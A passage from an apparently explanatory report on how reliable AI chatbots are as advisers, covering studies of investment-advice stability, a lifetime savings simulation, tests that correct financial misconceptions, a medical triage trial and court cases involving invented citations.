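| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
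| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

One profile describes a 46-year-old with $37,000 in financial assets. For that person, a shift of 24 to 35 percentage points would move about $8,900 to $13,000 into or out of stocks. The advice hardly changed when the researchers repeated a prompt, so random sampling explains little of the effect. Rewording the prompt or setting the temperature to 0 also made little difference.

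Some people's willingness to take risks may really have changed, since the 2008 financial crisis came between the two surveys. The researchers therefore repeated the test with 171 people in Basel and Berlin who had rated their willingness to take risks twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between. The recommended share of stocks changed by 11 to 18 percentage points on average, about as much as before.

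Advice should respond to a client's attitude to risk, so the harder question is how much movement is too much. Bakshi and colleagues treat each answer as the person's true attitude plus random error. They then estimate how much of a change in the answer reflects a change in attitude:

λ = (ρ − *R*²) / (1 − *R*²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33

Here ρ is the correlation between the answers in the two years, and *R*² is the share of the variation in answers that age, income and the other facts can predict. On this estimate, if a client's answer moves by one level, the adviser should shift their view of the client's attitude by only a third of a level.

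To find out how each model would respond to an answer it could fully trust, the researchers told the models that answers to the question were very reliable. Five models' advice depended on the answer about as much as it had without that information. Without it, the two Claude models had discounted the answer somewhat. Overall, the recommendations moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as they would have if the models had allowed for error in the answer.

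That ratio depends on several assumptions, including that the models treated the statement about reliability as true. It also shrinks if the answers are more reliable than the survey suggests. With ρ at 0.8, which is higher than in any single-question test the researchers know of, Claude Sonnet 5.5's swings would be about the right size and the other models' would be 1.3 to 1.5 times too large. The changes in the table do not depend on these assumptions.

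Younger people got the least stable advice. The average change was 20 points for households under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models limited how much stock they recommended to older clients, whatever the clients' attitude to risk. Poorer households also saw larger changes, but most of that difference disappeared after the researchers accounted for age.

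Telling the models that the answer was unreliable made their advice steadier, but they then advised clients who had said they would take no financial risk to hold 22% of their assets in stocks instead of 4%. Adding the clients' answers to three questions about specific investments reduced the changes for most models, but it also made the advice for different clients more alike.

Asking the client worked much better. In a scripted test with 200 households, changing the client's previous answer by one level moved the recommended share of stocks by an average of 33.5 points when the adviser didn't ask about the change. When the adviser asked and the client said the new answer was a mistake, the advice moved by only 1.9 points. When the client said the change was deliberate, the advice moved slightly further than it had without the question.

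This is a best case, because the researchers supplied both the question and a clear reply. In the main test, the models had to reply with a number and could not ask questions. The mortgage question in the Which? test suggests that chatbots do ask for missing facts in ordinary use, but it does not show whether they would question an answer the user had already given. Bakshi and colleagues measured only the recommendations, not what clients would gain or lose by them, which would require simulating savings over a lifetime.

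### The same questions every day for ten weeks

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, so its results don't depend on a single day's answers. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Full Fact's staff marked the responses to 22 of the questions by hand, judging whether the answers were factual, current, consistent over time, open about sources and uncertainty, and balanced on political questions.

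The benchmark's questions range from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and asylum support, and they are not mainly about money. Of these two topics, only asylum support, which provides housing and money, concerns an entitlement. Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics.

The errors Full Fact did find resemble those in the Which? tests. Chatbots sometimes gave outdated figures as current or missed a policy change. Several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. The same mistake could mislead a taxpayer in Scotland, where income tax rates differ from England's. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped answering coherently.

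Asking the same questions every day reveals inconsistency that a single test would miss, but it does not identify the cause. An answer could change because of random sampling, a new search result or an update to the product. Repetition also does not make 22 questions more representative of what people ask. The Open Data Institute (ODI) used a far larger set of about 22,000 questions based on the British government's website, including some on tax and benefits. It found that the quality of every model's answers varied widely, with a "long tail" of poor ones. A model with a good average score could therefore give a very bad answer to a particular question.

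### Errors that self-checking could catch

The audits contain all four kinds of wrong answer:

| Kind of error | Examples | Information needed to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up fact | ChatGPT's nonexistent savings product | The bank's current list of products |
| Outdated fact | Old capital gains tax rates; the closed Pensions Advisory Service | A current official page |
| Faulty calculation | Grok's total of $4,900 for rent and utilities | None beyond the question |
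| Advice that does not fit the person | American insurance rules for a British traveller; a portfolio based on a mistaken answer about risk | The user's location or actual attitude to risk |

None of these audits had the chatbots check their own answers, so any conclusion about self-checking has to come from the earlier experiments. Grok's sum is the easiest to check, since a model or a calculator can add the two numbers again. Repeated sampling might also expose the invented savings product if the chatbot named a different product each time. But a model can't confirm from memory that a bank offers an account today, so even a product it names every time has to be checked with a search.

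Self-checking is less likely to catch an outdated tax rate, because a model may repeat the same rate on every check. Copilot and AI Overviews use web results but still gave old rates, so a search helps only if it finds the current page and the model uses it.

The planted Isa error is a special case because the false figure came from the user. ChatGPT and Copilot may well have learned the correct limit, since it is widely published. Asking them separately for the annual Isa limit, as in Chain-of-Verification, could therefore have exposed the mistake. Asking another chatbot could also have worked, because three of the tools corrected the figure.

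Self-checking is least useful when the advice does not fit the person. In the risk audit, a user who repeated a prompt would have received almost the same recommendation each time, even if it was based on an answer the user would not give again. Someone who receives different advice because of their race also has no reason to suspect it, unless they resubmit the question with their race changed.

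Users can sometimes supply the missing details. Wilson told Rowe that the answers were much better when the question said the user was in the UK. But users have to know which details matter, and a traveller who has never compared insurance rules between countries may not think to mention where they live.

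## Simulations, trials and records of what happens when people act on AI answers

An audit can grade a chatbot's answer, but the answer only helps or harms somebody who acts on it. Many people now get financial answers they could act on. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 1,000 American adults, and 48% said they had used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the past three months, most often about saving and investing. The paper also cites 2025 surveys by J.D. Power, a consumer research firm, and Lloyds Banking Group that found similar rates, around half of adults in the US and the UK.

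Gallup's figure is much lower, at 18% of Americans who had looked for financial guidance in the past year. Choukhmane and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, whose users may be more comfortable with AI than most people. None of these figures measures how many people did what the chatbot suggested.

### A lifetime of following a chatbot's advice

Choukhmane and colleagues simulated what would happen if people followed a chatbot's financial advice for a whole working life, which nobody has yet done. Each person in their survey wrote three prompts, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year, and one asking how to invest. After screening, 952 people's prompts remained. The prompts were short. The descriptions of finances averaged 43 words, and only 34% of people included a dollar amount in theirs.

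The researchers then created 1,000 simulated people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. For each person, a program repeats four steps every year:

1. It picks the prompts of a survey participant of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces any figures in them with the simulated person's own.
2. It sends the prompts to GPT-5.2, which replies in 200 words or fewer.
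3. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converts the reply into dollar amounts to spend and to put into bonds, diversified stock funds, individual stocks and other risky assets such as crypto or gold.
4. The program draws pay changes, job losses and investment returns at random, based on American data, and updates the person's finances.

In one example, a 26-year-old has $62,223 a year after tax and $24,380 in savings. GPT-5.2 suggests an emergency fund, automatic investing and a separate account for fun. GPT-5 Mini turns this advice into $44,378 of spending, $5,400 for bonds and $12,445 for stock funds.

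The researchers compared the results with life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should spread their spending and investment risk over a lifetime. It broadly recommends a savings buffer, a diversified holding of stocks, and a smaller share in stocks later in life. Many survey participants did not follow it. A third held no stocks, and in every age group more than 20% had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. Virtually all the simulated people had more than $10,000 by age 30, and nearly all owned stocks. Their average share in stocks was about 65% and declined after about age 45.

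Most of this improvement took years of following the advice. When the researchers applied a single round of advice to the survey participants' actual finances, the share who owned stocks rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

### Job loss, rebalancing and retirement

GPT-5.2 did worse on the finer points of the theory. When a simulated person lost their job and about half their income, the spending it recommended also fell by about half, even when they had plenty of savings. In the researchers' life-cycle model, which calculates the best choice each year, spending hardly fell, because savings are meant to cover such a gap.

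GPT-5.2 also seldom recommended rebalancing. If stocks rise faster than bonds, they become a larger part of a portfolio, and an investor who wants to keep the same level of risk has to sell some. Its advice tended to cover where to put new savings and leave existing holdings unchanged. The share of the portfolio in stocks therefore moved almost one for one with the market, about twice as closely as an earlier study had found for real households.

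More than 98% of the withdrawals recommended for retirees were 4% of savings or less, in line with a popular rule of thumb. Almost nobody in the life-cycle model withdrew so little. The simulated retirees who followed this advice ran little risk of running out of money, but they spent less than they could have afforded.

The researchers summarised this caution with a discount factor, which measures how much a person values a benefit next year relative to the same benefit now and is normally a little below 1. A value of 1.034 best fitted GPT-5.2's advice, as if people cared more about the future than the present. A detailed prompt written by the researchers, with full financial information and an explicit reference to life-cycle planning, lowered it to 0.99. That prompt also made spending steadier after a job loss, but it did not increase rebalancing. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra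 gave similar advice on the ordinary prompts, so the weaknesses are not limited to GPT-5.2.

### Who gets the better advice

The researchers reran the simulation using prompts from one group of people at a time to see how much the wording of a request matters. Pay, job losses and market returns were identical in every run.

| Prompts written by | Average wealth at 60, against the comparison group | Main cause |
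|---|---|---|
| People who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong | $46,000 (4.1%) lower | 1.6 points less in stocks |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice | $100,000 (5.7%) lower | Lower saving |
| Women | $60,000 (4.1%) lower | 2.9 points less in stocks |

Men and women might get different advice because they ask different things or because the model treats them differently. To separate these causes, the researchers took the 83% of prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to each. For that year, the model's recommended share in diversified stock funds was 1.50 percentage points lower for women's prompts with the female label than for men's prompts with the male label. The content of the prompts accounted for 0.96 points of the difference, or about two-thirds, and the label for 0.54. This split covers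 only one year's investment advice, and the researchers did not divide the $60,000 gap in the same way.

Adding "I am Black", "I am Asian" or "I am White" had no measurable effect on GPT-5.2's investment advice, but in the audit by Cude and colleagues, DeepSeek's recommended share of bonds differed greatly by race. Choukhmane and colleagues caution that developers may have trained GPT-5.2 to ignore explicit statements of race, in which case it could still respond to a name or dialect that suggests race.

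### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated people follow the chatbot's recommendations exactly, every year for nearly seven decades, so Choukhmane and colleagues describe their results as the effect of following advice rather than receiving it. Real people may ignore advice to buy stocks or abandon it when the market falls. The paper cites early evidence that users of an AI-powered investment adviser acted on its recommendations but got worse returns for the risk they took when they intervened more.

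The simulation also excludes borrowing, housing and insurance, so it cannot show what happens when someone with card debt receives advice meant for someone without it. Many factual errors would also disappear in the third step. If GPT-5.2 recommended a savings account that did not exist, GPT-5 Mini would probably record a deposit in bonds, and the simulated saver would earn the usual return, whereas a real saver would have to find out that the account did not exist. The results are therefore good evidence about GPT-5.2's general strategy but weak evidence about the kinds of error Which? found.

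Random variation is another difference. When the researchers sent the same prompt five times, the standard deviation was typically 6.5 percentage points for the recommended share in stocks and $3,220 for recommended annual spending. Many of these fluctuations cancel out over a simulated lifetime, but they can't for a person who asks about a pension only once.

### Correcting financial misconceptions

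*Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with real people. Participants rated their agreement with ten common misconceptions, such as the belief that commission-free trades cost nothing, on a scale from −100 to 100, without being told that they were misconceptions. Each participant then explained why they believed the statement they had rated highest, discussed it with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and rated it again.

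The researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue against the misconception, and its prompt included finance professors' reasons why it was wrong. In the first experiment, which had a final sample of 239 people, agreement with the misconception fell by about 30 points more than agreement with a neutral statement, such as that cats are better pets than dogs. The difference was about 18 points after adjusting for how strongly people had held each belief. The 114 people who returned ten days later still agreed with the misconception less than they had at the start.

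The second experiment shows how much depended on the instruction to persuade. It compared four groups, with 721 people in total after exclusions:

| Activity | Change in agreement, compared with the unrelated task | Share who became more convinced of the misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot told to change their mind | −49 points | about 8% |
| Chatbot told to discuss the belief neutrally | No clear change | 28% |
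| Writing down their own reasons | No clear change | about 20% |
| Unrelated task | – | 11% |

The 49-point figure may be too high. Only the persuasion group had to send at least three relevant messages to stay in the analysis, and the researchers excluded 24% of that group, compared with 1–5% of the other groups. But even if none of the excluded people had changed their minds, the average effect would have been about 37 points.

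The neutral chatbot may have made matters worse because GPT-4o's answers on these subjects are inconsistent. When the researchers asked it five times to rate its agreement with each statement, its average ratings favoured several of the misconceptions. The corrections therefore show that a model can present an expert's argument persuasively, but not that it would have identified the error without help. In ordinary use, the user doesn't tell the chatbot which of their beliefs is mistaken, and the prompt doesn't contain a professor's rebuttal.

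Wrong answers can also be persuasive, since participants in the experiment by Jones and colleagues often followed an assistant that was always wrong. Ross and colleagues measured only what people said they believed, and someone who no longer thinks that commission-free trading costs nothing may still trade as often as before.

### How people read confident and hedged answers

Most users can't compare an answer with an expert's reasoning, so they have to judge it partly by how it sounds. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites a study by Steyvers and colleagues, which found that people overestimate a model's accuracy when they read its default explanations. It also cites work by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when sources were provided or the explanation was inconsistent.

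Sources help mainly if people open them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that users tend to trust an answer with references even when the references are invented or irrelevant, and that their trust usually falls once they check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which also summarizes the experiments, reports that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can increase trust even when the support is weak.

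The evidence on whether models should express doubt is mixed. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved people's accuracy as well as their trust. Another study, reviewed in the paper on false trust, found that confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the model's real accuracy but didn't improve their decisions. Hedging can improve a decision only if the model hedges more on its wrong answers than on its right ones, which models often fail to do.

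The way uncertainty is displayed also affects how people use an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a large experiment in which people were shown uncertainty about individual tokens, about the relations that an answer asserts, or about the answer as a whole. Marking individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often, without any sign that they were better at detecting errors. Marking relations made them click fewer links and do fewer web searches, seemingly because they treated the display as a substitute for checking. Rating the whole answer made them less confident in their own final answers, which may be useful if it leads them to consult somebody else before acting.

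### Chatbots and medical decisions

One in six American adults consults a chatbot about health at least once a month, according to surveys cited in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The paper's randomised study tested whether consulting a chatbot helps. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a patient should consider.

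The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted health website. Given a medical scenario, participants chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient.

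| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real person with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their score when given the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary details. Participants were also only slightly better than chance at choosing among the models' suggestions. The models proposed an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, while 39% of the conditions in participants' final answers were correct.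 One participant explained their decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The models also made errors. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The data are from August to October 2024, and current models have more medical knowledge and may respond with better questions. Participants were also reading about an illness rather than suffering from one. But a higher score on medical questions would not by itself solve the problem, because these models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given all the facts. Command R+ also searched the web before answering, but its users were no more successful than the control group.

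Simulated patients did better than real people, and their scores in each scenario predicted real people's scores weakly or not at all. The lifetime simulation may have similar flaws. Choukhmane and colleagues avoided part of this problem by collecting prompts from real people, but their simulated savers never misread a reply, forget part of it or pick the wrong suggestion.

### Invented citations in court

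Court decisions record what happened to some people who acted on a chatbot's answer. Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. Most involve citations of cases that do not exist. The database excludes decisions in which such reliance was only alleged, though Charlotin makes an exception for some in which nobody confirmed that the party had used AI.

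The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023. Two lawyers representing a client in a suit against an airline filed a document citing at least six cases that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Using ChatGPT again had only added detail to the original error, which a search of court records would have exposed.

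The database's page listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 2,334 by 23 November. The number of new cases seems to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely attributes the decline to better models and tools.

Part of the fall may come from delays in finding cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database's total at about 712 at the end of 2025. The quarterly figures for 2026, including 117 cases so far in the fourth quarter, add up to 1,390, which leaves about 940 from earlier years, so more than 200 of those older cases must have entered the database after December 2025. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

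A researcher can't calculate an error rate from a count like this without knowing how many filings used AI and how many invented citations nobody noticed. The count can also rise because judges check more carefully or write about the problem more often. Charlotin says that, "all things considered", there are not that many cases.

Sobel, Liu and Park looked for invalid citations in millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). One reason they suggest is that people often cite cases incorrectly even without AI. A few thousand invented cases could easily go unnoticed among the ordinary mistakes in so many documents, so the problem may still be real, but the result suggests that invented citations are a small part of all faulty ones.

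Scientific papers provide clearer evidence because references are easier to check in bulk. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Nonexistent references rose sharply after language models came into wide use, and a conservative estimate for 2025 alone is 146,932. That is 0.13% of the references in the audit, but the audit also covers earlier years, so the share for 2025 must be higher.

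### Who pays for a wrong answer

In the court records, the person who relied on the chatbot usually bears the consequences. Lawyers have training and can often afford a fine, but about 60% of the American cases in the database by June 2026 involved people representing themselves, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. Hicks (2026) writes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that such people often use AI because they cannot get a lawyer. In one 2023 case against Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, a court dismissed a self-represented person's complaint and ordered them to pay legal costs. The database tracks what courts do to the parties who file invented material, so it provides little evidence on whether anybody could recover the loss from the company behind the chatbot.

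Similarly, a saver who pays too much into an Isa on a chatbot's advice has to sort it out with the tax authority, and AI companies can point to their warnings to double-check answers, as Google did in its reply to the consumer group Which?.

Advice can benefit people on average and still seriously harm some of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 savers follow a chatbot and each gains $500 from better general advice, but ten of them also lose $20,000 through a factual error. The group gains $300,000 overall, an average of $300 per person, but those ten people are each $19,500 worse off. The average stays positive as long as fewer than 25 savers in 1,000 suffer such an error. No study has yet measured either the gain or the loss for real users, and the lifetime simulation estimates something more like the $500 gain than the risk of a $20,000 loss.

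The comparison also depends on what people would do without the chatbot. Bean and colleagues' control group had good free health information and did at least as well as the people with a chatbot. Many savers have no such alternative. Choukmhane and colleagues note that human financial advisers are often expensive and sometimes give poor or self-interested advice, and a third of the people they surveyed owned no stocks. A chatbot's suggestion to build an emergency fund and buy a diversified fund is probably an improvement for somebody with no savings plan, and they can adjust the amounts later. The same person takes a much larger risk by relying on a chatbot for a filing deadline, a tax rate or the medical history that a travel insurer requires, because one wrong detail can be expensive and they may discover it too late to correct it.
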